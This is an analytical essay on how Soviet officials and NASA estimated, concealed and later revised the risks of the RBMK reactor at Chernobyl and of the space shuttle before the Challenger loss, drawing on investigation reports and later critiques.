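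The operators could not easily tell when the margin was too low. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, and there was no alarm. On the night of 26 April they were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps. The reactor was at about 6% of full power, with a margin of about seven rods. Somebody pressed the emergency button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though steam from the slowing pumps may have begun the surge. They also blame the operators for breaking the margin rule and improvising changes to the test.

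### Leningrad, Chernobyl and Ignalina

The first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, had a serious accident on 30 November 1975, about a year after it entered commercial service. The accident released radioactivity, and officials said a manufacturing defect had destroyed a fuel channel. Shlyakhter and Wilson, who date the accident to October, call it a partial meltdown. If Skliarov's odds covered partial meltdowns and applied to each reactor, the chance of one in the reactor's first year was 1 in 10,000. He may have meant only the destruction of a whole core, but he didn't say so.

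The ministry responsible for the reactor's design appointed a group to refine the safety rules for RBMKs. The Shteynberg commission concluded from the group's resolution of May 1976 that the group had understood that the real cause was the reactor's own characteristics. The group wanted urgent work on whether the shutdown system could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, the reactor's scientific manager, also wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but no plant had one ten years later.

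To reduce the instability, the designers decided in 1976 to raise the share of fissile uranium in the fuel from 1.8% to 2%, which lowered the void coefficient, and to add automatic controls for separate parts of the core. But the coefficient still approached +5β as the new fuel aged. Malko writes that experiments in the late 1970s had already suggested a better remedy. Fuel with 2.4% fissile uranium, and about 80 absorbers left permanently in the core, would have brought the coefficient below 1β. The plants received the new fuel and absorbers only after the Chernobyl accident.

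In September 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1. The IAEA's advisers regard this and the Leningrad accident as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, and judge that the two events led to very limited changes at most. Both were near misses, events that do little harm compared with a disaster but include some of the steps that lead to one.

Engineers measured the positive scram effect in November and December 1983, while starting up two new reactors, unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and unit 4 at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute wrote on 23 December that if the power fell by half, for example because a turbine had stopped, the margin would shrink and the power would become uneven from top to bottom. A scram might then add reactivity. The institute thought further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods, studying accidents using the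 rods' true behaviour and, until that work was done, limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The Shteynberg commission believed these steps might have prevented the disaster.

The chief designer may have known about the effect for much longer. In February 1977 he proposed that the emergency signal also drive a set of short rods into the bottom of the core. According to the commission, this was meant to offset the effect. Most plants, including Chernobyl's unit 4, never adopted the proposal.

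### The letter of 2 February 1984

Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, has published a translation of a letter about the Ignalina measurements. The website's introduction attributes the letter to operators at Ignalina, but it is signed by Y. M. Cherkashov, deputy head of the chief designer's institute in Moscow. He sent it to several Moscow organisations, including the Kurchatov Institute, and to the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants.

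The section on the emergency rods in the Shteynberg commission's report cites a letter from the same institute, with the same date and recommended limits on withdrawing rods. It is almost certainly the same letter, although the registration numbers differ, perhaps because of a copying error.

Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that decisions on it had already been made. The largest increase in reactivity engineers had measured was 0.03β, about 3% of the amount needed for a runaway. He wrote that the effect occurred only when rods moved from their highest position while the power was concentrated low in the core. Nobody had ever observed it when all the rods dropped together, because the rods already partway in hid it.

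Cherkashov's reassurance was much weaker than it seemed. The engineers had taken the Ignalina and Chernobyl measurements on new reactors, and in a new core extra steam slightly weakened the reaction. In an older core, a small increase in reactivity from the rods could produce steam, which would add far more reactivity than the rods had. Cherkashov did not mention the void coefficient, which measures this effect of steam. His reassurance about dropping all the rods together also depended on operators leaving dozens of them partly inserted, and they had not done so on the night of the accident.

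Two later criticisms bear on his other claims. Malko rejects the claim, made in a document from the chief designer's organisation, that the power must be concentrated low in the core, because it was skewed upwards on the night of the accident. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in a 1987 report, quoted by the Shteynberg commission, that unusual signals of excess power had repeatedly followed scrams at RBMKs and that the power ministry had not demanded thorough investigations. If so, the effect may have appeared in service without anyone recognising it.

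Cherkashov proposed lengthening the joint between the boron and the graphite so that no water would remain in the core below the graphite. He also proposed returning to a rod without graphite, which the designers had rejected years earlier for lack of testing, and suggested lowering the core's height to 6 metres. In the meantime, he recommended that operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

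Even this limit was flawed, because it counted rods inserted only half a metre, which absorb few neutrons. Chernobyl's unit 4 had 211 rods, of which 61 would have had to stay partly inserted. The commission found that operators could have obeyed the limit with a reactivity margin equivalent to only three to five rods, lower than the margin on the night of the accident.

### Why the designers left the rods and the rules alone

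One explanation from the IAEA's advisers is that people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. No calculation contradicted this belief. The Shteynberg commission concluded that the designers knew about the faults but had not worked out their possible consequences, and so did not understand that they could lead to a disaster. Soviet computers were poor, and suitable three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. This looks more like overconfidence than concealment, although the designers could have asked for calculations of the consequences years earlier.

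New rods for every RBMK would have taken time and money, and Cherkashov wrote that the work was already planned. In December 1984 a government council on nuclear power approved proposals to bring the older reactors partly into line with the safety rules. The proposals left out some of the reactor characteristics that later proved decisive in the Chernobyl accident.

A limit on withdrawing rods required only a change in the operating instructions. But a plant's director could not make an important change without the agreement of the chief designer, the scientific manager, the organisation that designed the plant as a whole and the regulator. A director who received the letter in February 1984 could reasonably assume that others were dealing with the matter. The chief designer's institute had announced that it intended to impose the limit, but it never did.

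The designers also faced a legal difficulty. The operating instructions described the margin as a way of keeping power evenly spread through the core. If the instructions had included a warning that a low margin could make the emergency shutdown fail, the designers would have been admitting that they had left operators to do the work of an automatic safety system, which the commission thought was unlawful. A. K. Kalugin, a Kurchatov scientist, gave a more innocent explanation in 1990. He said that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced Soviet engineers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

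Within six weeks of the disaster, officials announced changes that included 30 extra absorbers in each core, a minimum margin of 30 rods instead of 15, and new stops that kept nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They could hardly have worked all of this out from scratch in that time. The extra absorbers used up neutrons, so the plants later needed richer fuel.

### The plan and the people who approved the reactor

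In 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMKs. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK came last on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the following year because its equipment was easier to obtain.

Demand for electricity also influenced the shutdown system. According to its design documents, the usual practice of dropping the rods quickly in an emergency was "unacceptable" for a plant that supplied a large share of its grid. The designers made the system lower the power in a controlled way after most faults and stop the reactor completely only if the plant lost all electricity. The Shteynberg commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid.

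Plant managers faced similar pressure, because bonuses and penalties depended on planned output. Engineers measured the positive scram effect at Unit 4 in December 1983. The unit entered service that month without the turbine test it should have passed first, and the operators were still trying to complete that test in April 1986.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, was responsible for the reactor's design and research and supplied its fuel. The chief designer and the Kurchatov Institute approved the safety report for Chernobyl's units 3 and 4. Under the rules of the time, the designers could build a reactor in which a rise in power caused a further rise only if they explicitly proved it safe. They offered no proof, and although they were also supposed to list every departure from the rules, they listed none. Three supervisory bodies nevertheless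 approved the report in 1975, and one of them belonged to the same ministry until 1984. Some of the omissions may have been honest, since the designers did not understand their reactor well, but no independent body could find out.

The Communist Party's leaders heard much of this in secret. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) summarises the record of a Politburo meeting on 3 July 1986. At the meeting, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, called RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and named the ministry, the designers and the Kurchatov Institute among those responsible. He reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units during the five-year plan that ended in 1985, including 381 at RBMK plants. Even if all 15 RBMKs had run for the whole five years, each would have averaged about five a year. So many emergencies should have worried the ministries, though an operator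 could have been reassured that hundreds of shutdowns had ended without a disaster.

The evidence about people who objected is thinner. According to Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016), a popular article that cites no documents, the state inspectors Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin reported in 1983 that the reactor type was dangerous and would eventually have a serious accident, but their superiors ignored them. After the disaster, a court sentenced Laushkin to two years in prison, where he died. The article also quotes the historian David Marples as writing that at least one official had lost his job for drawing attention to the RBMK's defects. If these accounts are accurate, other engineers had good reason to keep quiet.

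Criticism of the builders could appear in print. About a month before the accident, Lyubov Kovalevska, who lived near the plant, complained in a Kyiv publication about poor concrete and workmanship at the plant. As Greenwald describes it, her article was about construction, not the reactor's design.

### How much secrecy explains

Shlyakhter and Wilson argue that secrecy made the Chernobyl accident inevitable, because people who do not hear about others' mistakes can learn only from their own. After a store of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals in September 1957, the authorities withheld data on the accident until around the end of the Soviet period. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, testified that he had not known about earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

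His ignorance mattered because the operators at Leningrad had also let the margin fall well below 15 rods before the accident in 1975. If Chernobyl's staff had known this, and that the official explanation was false, they would have had much more reason to respect the margin. Outside experts might also have helped. After Soviet officials released data on the disaster in 1986, Western analysts suspected the positive scram effect before those officials acknowledged it.

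But the designers had the measurements, so secrecy does not explain why they did so little. The positive scram effect was also known at Chernobyl. Engineers had measured it on unit 4, and Cherkashov's letter went to the plant's director. Malko reports that RBMK operators called it the "end-rods effect". They had not learned, however, that it could turn a shutdown into a runaway if too few rods were in the core. The IAEA also concluded that Soviet organisations had not applied the lessons of Three Mile Island, although the Americans had published these in detail.

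Secrecy therefore seems to have been one cause among several. It kept the operators from connecting the Leningrad accident with the rods and outsiders from doing the calculation that the designers had neglected. American opponents of nuclear power could threaten to sue for the AEC's unpublished study, but Soviet citizens had no comparable way to challenge the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Even so, an open system would have needed someone with the authority to limit the withdrawal of rods and a strong reason to do so.

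Secrecy may also help explain Skliarov's figure. His name is not on the letter's mailing list, and his ministry was Ukrainian, while the reactor's designers worked for a ministry in Moscow. He may have believed the odds he gave. The designers had more reason to doubt them, but the Shteynberg commission found that, at the highest level, they "kept asserting that the RBMK reactor was extremely safe".

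## What Soviet officials disclosed after Chernobyl, 1986 to 1992

The people best able to explain an accident are often those who designed the machine, and they have as much at stake in the explanation as they had in the original risk estimate. In August 1986 the Soviet Union had 21 large RBMK reactors running or under construction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, the type supplied about half of the country's nuclear electricity. If the design had caused the accident, all of these reactors were dangerous and the institutes that had approved them were responsible, but if the operators had caused it, the other reactors could keep running.

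At a secret meeting on 3 July 1986, the Politburo heard a good deal about the reactor's design. Less than eight weeks later, a Soviet delegation told foreign experts that the operators were mainly to blame for the accident.

### The account given in Vienna

More than 500 experts attended the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov, first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, led the Soviet delegation. The delegation's paper was the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). Legasov's institute and the chief designer's institute had both supplied material for it. The paper blamed "a combination of several unlikely events" and described a long series of violations by the operators. Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reported Legasov as saying that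 the sequence of human actions was so unlikely that the plant's designer had not included it in his plans.

The delegation did admit some faults. It acknowledged that steam could raise the reactor's power, and its planned repairs included richer fuel and longer control rods. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* quoted Legasov as saying the designers had made "a tremendous psychological mistake". But he meant that they had failed to foresee how badly operators might behave.

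The delegation did not mention the positive scram effect, by which the shutdown rods could at first increase the power. Its paper claimed that an emergency shutdown reduced reactivity by 1β per second, enough to offset any effect that raised it. The Kurchatov Institute had warned in December 1983 that a shutdown might raise reactivity. N. A. Shteynberg, who later led the regulator's investigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that the institute had examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, that the descending rods and the steam together caused the runaway. He was recalling this decades later, but the 1983 warning shows that the institute already knew of the danger, though some delegates may not have.

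Shteynberg did not know who had decided to leave the rods out. He assumed that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building had persuaded the government to protect the nuclear industry's reputation.

### A report written in a week

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, between 30 August and 5 September, with Soviet experts available to help. The group praised the "frank and open presentation" and blamed the accident on a "series of wilful violations" by the operators, combined with features of the reactor. It also warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

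The visitors had little evidence for checking the Soviet account. Much of their information about the last few minutes before the accident came from Soviet calculations, and they had no evidence to show whether the plant's rules suited the reactor. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers recalled that they had found the explanation plausible and had not looked for another. The Soviet delegation's openness about the steam effect probably made the visitors less likely to suspect that it was leaving out something about the control rods. Richard Kennedy, who led the American delegation, said that the visitors had "heard more than we probably expected".

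The Soviet account also suited the nuclear industries of other countries. Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, told reporters that he did not see "a lot of relevance to American systems", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*. He had good grounds, since American plants had strong containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked, and the tendency to race out of control was peculiar to the Soviet design. Western officials could have said the same if they had known about the rods, but they would also have had to discuss engineers who had measured a dangerous fault and left it in place for years, which could happen in any country.

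Western analysts discovered the omission when they used the Vienna data to model the accident. Some could not reproduce the power surge, because power had been concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used, and this made the effect of steam too weak to explain the surge. They looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

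### The corrections of 1992

Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, began his investigation after telling the head of the Soviet regulator in 1989 that the Vienna account was false. The chief designer's institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the reactor's recorded data or the operators' logs. He found them among the evidence from the criminal case, which the Soviet Supreme Court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. Many specialists within the ministry responsible for the reactor also helped him.

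The IAEA's advisers published his commission's findings with their own revised report, INSAG-7, and corrected much of what they had written in 1986:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| An operator's mistake made the power collapse to 30 megawatts | The cause was unknown, and the control system may not have worked properly |
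| Operators broke the rules by disabling the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
| Operators broke the rules by blocking the shutdown signal from the turbines | The rules required them to block it at low power |
| Operators disabled the shutdown signal for low water in the steam drums | A signal set at a lower water level still worked |
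| Operators should not have run all eight cooling pumps | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps apparently exceeded the limits |
| Operators let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, but probably did not know its value at the time |

The supposed 700-megawatt rule came from remarks that Soviet experts made to the advisers in the week after the meeting. The advisers also erred in 1986 by giving the required minimum reactivity margin as 30 rods. The minimum was 15 until Soviet officials raised it after the accident.

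In 1986 the advisers thought the turbine signal would have saved the reactor by shutting it down when the test began, 36 seconds before somebody pressed the emergency button. They later corrected this view. The signal would have sent the same faulty rods into the core, and they now thought it might well have destroyed the reactor at the start of the test.

INSAG-7 was also much harsher about the designers. It called it "reprehensible" that the fault in the control rods had been known for so long and had not been fixed, and said that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet delegation had disclosed the fault.

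### The charges that remained

INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts or more, could not reach that power, and went ahead at 200 after changing the procedure on the spot. The advisers considered this the operators' worst action, because the reactor was by then in a very different condition from the one planned. The operators had also withdrawn so many control rods that an emergency shutdown would have been too weak at first even if the rods had been well designed. They had run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling disconnected, which did not contribute to the accident but showed how lightly they took such protections.

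Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, had written the test programme and was in the control room that night. He thought the INSAG advisers were still shielding the designers. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) insisted that the operators had pressed the emergency button calmly, to shut the reactor down at the end of the test. He concluded that the shutdown caused the explosion, whereas the advisers had written only that it "may well have been" decisive. He said he had chosen 700 megawatts himself because he expected to check some safety valves at the same time, and these needed a lot of steam.

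Dyatlov accepted that his staff had let the margin fall from 15 rods to eight. But he calculated that losing those seven rods had added only 0.14 percentage points to a steam effect that was already 2.5% to 3%, an increase of about a twentieth. The reactor would have been dangerously unstable even if the operators had kept to the limit.

Dyatlov had spent almost four years in prison for the accident and had a strong reason to blame others. But Shteynberg agrees with him that no alarm came before the button was pressed. The calculation is only a partial defence, because it covers only the steam. With a margin of seven instead of 15, the shutdown rods would at first strengthen the reaction. So the missing rods did matter, but nobody had explained this effect to the people who withdrew them.

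### The projected cancer deaths

Officials at the Vienna meeting also cut an estimate of the accident's eventual death toll. The Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Chernobyl Toll Estimated at 24,000* reported that on the second day, Morris Rosen of the IAEA and Dan Beninson, chairman of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body that recommends radiation limits, gave a tentative figure of 24,000 cancer deaths in the Soviet Union over 70 years. They applied a common rule of thumb, one extra death for every 10,000 man-rem, to the radiation doses in the Soviet report. A rem measures the biological effect of radiation, and man-rem are the doses of a whole population added together.

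Two days later the estimated cancer toll had fallen to about 5,000. Almost all of the first estimate had come from one Soviet number, 210 million man-rem from caesium in food. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Estimate of Post-Chernobyl Cancer Toll Lowered*, Western scientists urged the Soviet experts to recalculate that number. The region's sandy soil lets caesium reach plant roots unusually fast, which justified concern, but the Soviet team had also made the most cautious assumption at every step. Beninson thought the result was about ten times too high. Soviet officials had said privately that 24,000 was reasonable, so in this case the foreigners pressed for the lower number.

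The later evidence supports them on the dose. IEEE Spectrum's *Chernobyl's Stressful Aftereffects* gives a worldwide total of 600,000 person-sievert, or 60 million man-rem, with about 40% in the former Soviet states. That is a tenth of the original Soviet total. But the danger attributed to each unit of radiation rose. Pflugbeil (2006), a critic of the nuclear industry, points out that Beninson's commission adopted a risk factor in 1990 equivalent to five deaths per 10,000 man-rem. He applied it to the original Soviet doses and got about 120,300 deaths. His calculation combines the newer risk factor with doses that later work reduced. Both changes matter:

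| Dose to the Soviet population | Million man-rem | Deaths with the 1986 rule | Deaths with the 1990 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet report, August 1986 | 241 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| After the Vienna talks | 52 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Later estimate | 24 | 2,400 | 12,000 |

The cut was therefore scientifically defensible, although 5,000 now looks too low. But the IAEA's advisers handled it carelessly, and seem to have lowered their estimate of the health effects without lowering the dose it was based on. Their 1986 report still gave a dose of about 200 million man-rem, which implies 20,000 deaths. Yet it put the likely increase in cancer across most of the affected regions at around 0.03%, or roughly 2,900 deaths on top of the 9.5 million cancer deaths expected there from other causes.

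### The secret protocols

Inside the Soviet Union, the authorities had more control over what people learned. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, wrote in Time that the Soviet press reported radiation levels that were 1% or less of the true figures, and that he had at first believed the reassuring reports.

Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, gained access to the protocols of the Politburo's Chernobyl group after the failed coup of August 1991. Officials would not let her use the parliament's copying machine, so she copied the protocols at a newspaper office. She published them in 1992. In an essay for Savranskaya's collection, she quotes a protocol of 12 May 1986 that recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. In Vienna, the Soviet delegation reported 203 cases of radiation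 sickness, all among plant staff and firefighters.

On 8 May the health ministry had raised the public's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya believes this explains why hospitals soon discharged thousands of patients. The change may explain some of the discharges, but the number of people in hospital was still rising four days later, and many of the patients may have been there only for observation. Doctors may also have ruled out radiation sickness in some of the 345. The protocols she quotes are not enough to establish why the patients were discharged.

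The Politburo's group decided in secret to accept higher doses for people who could not judge the risk for themselves. On 23 June it allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where they would receive up to 10 rem in the first year. The evacuees had received 11.8 rem on average, according to the figures the delegation took to Vienna. Governments may have good reason to accept higher doses in an emergency, since evacuation also does harm.

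The group also had about 10,000 tonnes of contaminated meat in cold storage. Officials recommended mixing it with ten times as much clean meat in sausages and tinned food, and distributing these as widely as possible around the country. This kept each person's dose low. But by the rule of thumb used in Vienna, the expected number of deaths depends only on the total dose, so dilution would make the deaths impossible to trace without reducing their number.

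### What blame does to the estimate

Two months before the accident, Ukraine's power minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. On the last day of the Vienna meeting, Legasov said that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world", which, taken literally, was a lower estimate than the minister's. But he added that every country should check its reactors two or three times over.

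By April 1986 RBMK reactors had run for somewhere between 100 and 172 reactor-years, so one explosion suggests a rate of very roughly one in 100 per reactor-year. Blaming the explosion on a uniquely reckless crew, now in prison, allowed analysts to leave it out of the calculation. The reactor's record would then show no explosions, which is consistent with almost any low estimate of the risk.

Blaming the operators also makes another accident seem less likely. Suppose that an explosion requires six separate violations, each with a 1 in 100 chance. If they are independent, the chance of all six happening together is one in a trillion. But INSAG-7 showed that the rules had allowed or even required several of the supposed violations, so they were not rare. Others were not independent, because they arose from the crew's struggle to finish a delayed test on a reactor that was becoming harder to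 control. Without the false charges, the path to disaster was a low reactivity margin followed by an emergency shutdown, both of which had happened before at RBMK plants.

Soviet engineers had begun changing the reactors before the delegation went to Vienna, which suggests that they did not believe the public account. Foreign regulators heard about the repairs but not about all the defects they were meant to correct. Denton thought the changes were "moving in the right direction", but he could not say whether they were enough.

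## The space shuttle's failure probability, 1981 to 2011

Major reactor accidents are so rare that a single one cannot show whether an estimate of their probability was wrong. The space shuttle is a better test of such estimates, because NASA launched it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. A shuttle had an orbiter, which carried the astronauts and glided back to a runway, a large external fuel tank, and two solid-fuel rocket boosters. On 28 January 1986, on the 25th flight, the orbiter Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher.

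The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

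Estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would fail varied almost as much. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

### Why NASA had stopped calculating

NASA had no thorough risk assessment of its own for the shuttle, because a discouraging calculation from the Apollo moon programme had turned it against the method. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, that calculation put the chance of a successful mission at less than 5%, and NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm". The details are uncertain, since Jones relies on a 1989 magazine article, and a 2002 NASA risk-assessment guide introduces the story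 with "Legend has it".

The Apollo estimate was probably too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the analysts had entered cautious failure rates for each subsystem instead of average ones. The effect of this caution compounds across subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 100 subsystems to work, and each works 99.9% of the time. The mission then succeeds about 90% of the time. If the analyst cautiously enters 97% for each subsystem, the estimated chance of success falls below 5%.

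Apollo then landed astronauts on the moon repeatedly without losing anyone in space, which seemed to discredit the method as well as the inputs. For the shuttle, NASA mainly relied on engineers to list the ways each part could fail and the consequences. Parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle went on a list of critical items, which had 2,369 entries before Challenger and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it. The list contained no probabilities, so nobody could use it to decide which entries mattered most or to dispute a manager's claim that the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000.

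### The plutonium studies

NASA did need a failure probability for one purpose. It planned to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, on the shuttle and had to assess the risk that an accident would scatter the plutonium.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. His count included many early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. A shuttle had two boosters, so even if each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, one would fail about once in 50 flights.

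NASA's contractors had found similar rates. As Jones tells it, the first study for the Galileo launch found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA made an "engineering judgment" and assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force later complained that the study's data had been disregarded, "apparently per sponsor direction". A second study concluded that the boosters' record suggested a rate of around 1 in 100.

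In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing a shuttle's crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax of SERA, another contractor, made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. Both studies appear to be among those that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

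NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis, which put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon trace that figure to NASA's experts, who had done no formal analysis to support it. Early contractors had worked with small budgets and restricted data, and NASA had required them to treat its experts' opinions as data.

The Johnson analysis, dated February 1985, defended ignoring the record of earlier rockets on the grounds that they had been unmanned, whereas for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The argument has some merit, since NASA inspected the shuttle's boosters more carefully than most rockets. But a risk estimate 2,500 times lower than the first study's 1 in 40 needed a great deal of evidence,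 and NASA offered none.

Managers did not use the figure consistently either, and there seems to have been no single official estimate. They gave 1 in 100,000 for a booster, for the engines and for the whole shuttle, although two boosters and a set of engines at that rate already add up to 3 in 100,000. Bryan O'Connor, who directed the shuttle programme's operations in the 1990s, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that NASA's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000.

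### Fifty flights a year

To win approval for the shuttle, NASA assured the White House that each one would fly a hundred times at an average cost of $7.7 million per flight. According to *The Space Shuttle Program*, an encyclopedia article, planners expected about fifty missions a year. Apollo had strong support in Congress, but the shuttle was often at risk of cancellation, and Jones argues that this forced NASA to inflate its promises.

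A failure rate of 1 in 100 would have made this plan unworkable. At fifty flights a year, NASA would have lost an orbiter every two years on average, and each orbiter would have had only a 37% chance of surviving its hundred flights. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have lost an orbiter every 2,000 years on average.

The expectation of routine flight left shuttle crews with no means of escape after the test flights. According to the official accident report, quoted by Big Think, managers had assumed that the tests would resolve all the unknowns and that NASA could then certify the shuttle as "operational". Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the low estimate was that it encouraged ordinary citizens such as McAuliffe to fly.

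Although NASA managed only about five flights a year before the accident, Feynman found that engineers often could not keep up with the schedule under the original safety rules, and that officials then relaxed the rules. One rule had allowed NASA to use an engine part only for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, inspectors found the earliest known crack after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, though the crack could have formed at any time since the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds.

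Despite the pressure, Feynman saw no slipping of standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested the software as a hostile customer would, and NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious. Managers had, however, recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

### What one loss in 25 flights showed

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That was poor evidence for the managers' figure, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. The loss on the 25th was much more informative:

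| Claimed risk per flight | Who gave it | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins, lower estimate | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins, higher estimate | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 22% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 52% |

The loss of a shuttle within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. Someone who thought the managers' figure was 100 times as likely to be right as the engineers' on 27 January should have thought the engineers' figure was about 9 times as likely to be right a day later, after Challenger was lost. Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were far weaker evidence against the estimates for reactors.

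Feynman accepted that no practical number of flights could confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. But if the risk was much higher, near failures would appear early, and they had. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work by Kaplan, who showed that NASA could already have inferred a much higher failure probability from the shuttle's near misses before Challenger.

### The O-rings

The near misses that mattered most were in the boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections. On several flights the gas eroded the rings, and sometimes it blew past them. The damage varied between flights and between joints, and nobody fully understood why.

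Before Challenger's last flight, officials considered the erosion on an earlier flight, 51-C, where gas had eaten through a third of an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that O-rings were not supposed to erode. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

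NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, fitted to measurements from a similar material. Some of those measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high, so the real erosion could easily be double the prediction, even before accounting for the unpredictable strength of the gas jet.

The night before Challenger's final launch, forecasters predicted freezing weather, much colder than at any earlier launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a postponement during a teleconference with NASA. According to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, NASA's managers pushed back, and Thiokol's managers eventually gave their approval. In the morning the O-rings were too stiff to seal the booster joint, and the escaping gas ruptured the external tank.

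Jones writes that NASA's launch procedure required quantitative data to cancel a flight, and that an engineer's concern was not enough. The engineers could not provide that data because no shuttle had flown in such cold, so there was no direct record of how the seals would behave. NASA could have studied the damage on earlier flights, but the commission found that nobody had analysed it carefully.

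### What the managers believed

The commission concluded that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly accepted a risk and bypassed safety procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with a similar theory, that competition pushes organisations to break rules, but changed her mind because of the evidence. According to Jones's summary of her work, she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, managers who waived a launch restriction did so after a formal risk assessment.

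Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. Managers had assessed the O-ring damage, classed it as an acceptable risk and kept launching, until erosion no longer alarmed them. NASA's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Vaughan thought the commission, by blaming middle managers, had drawn attention away from the top administrators responsible for the pressure.

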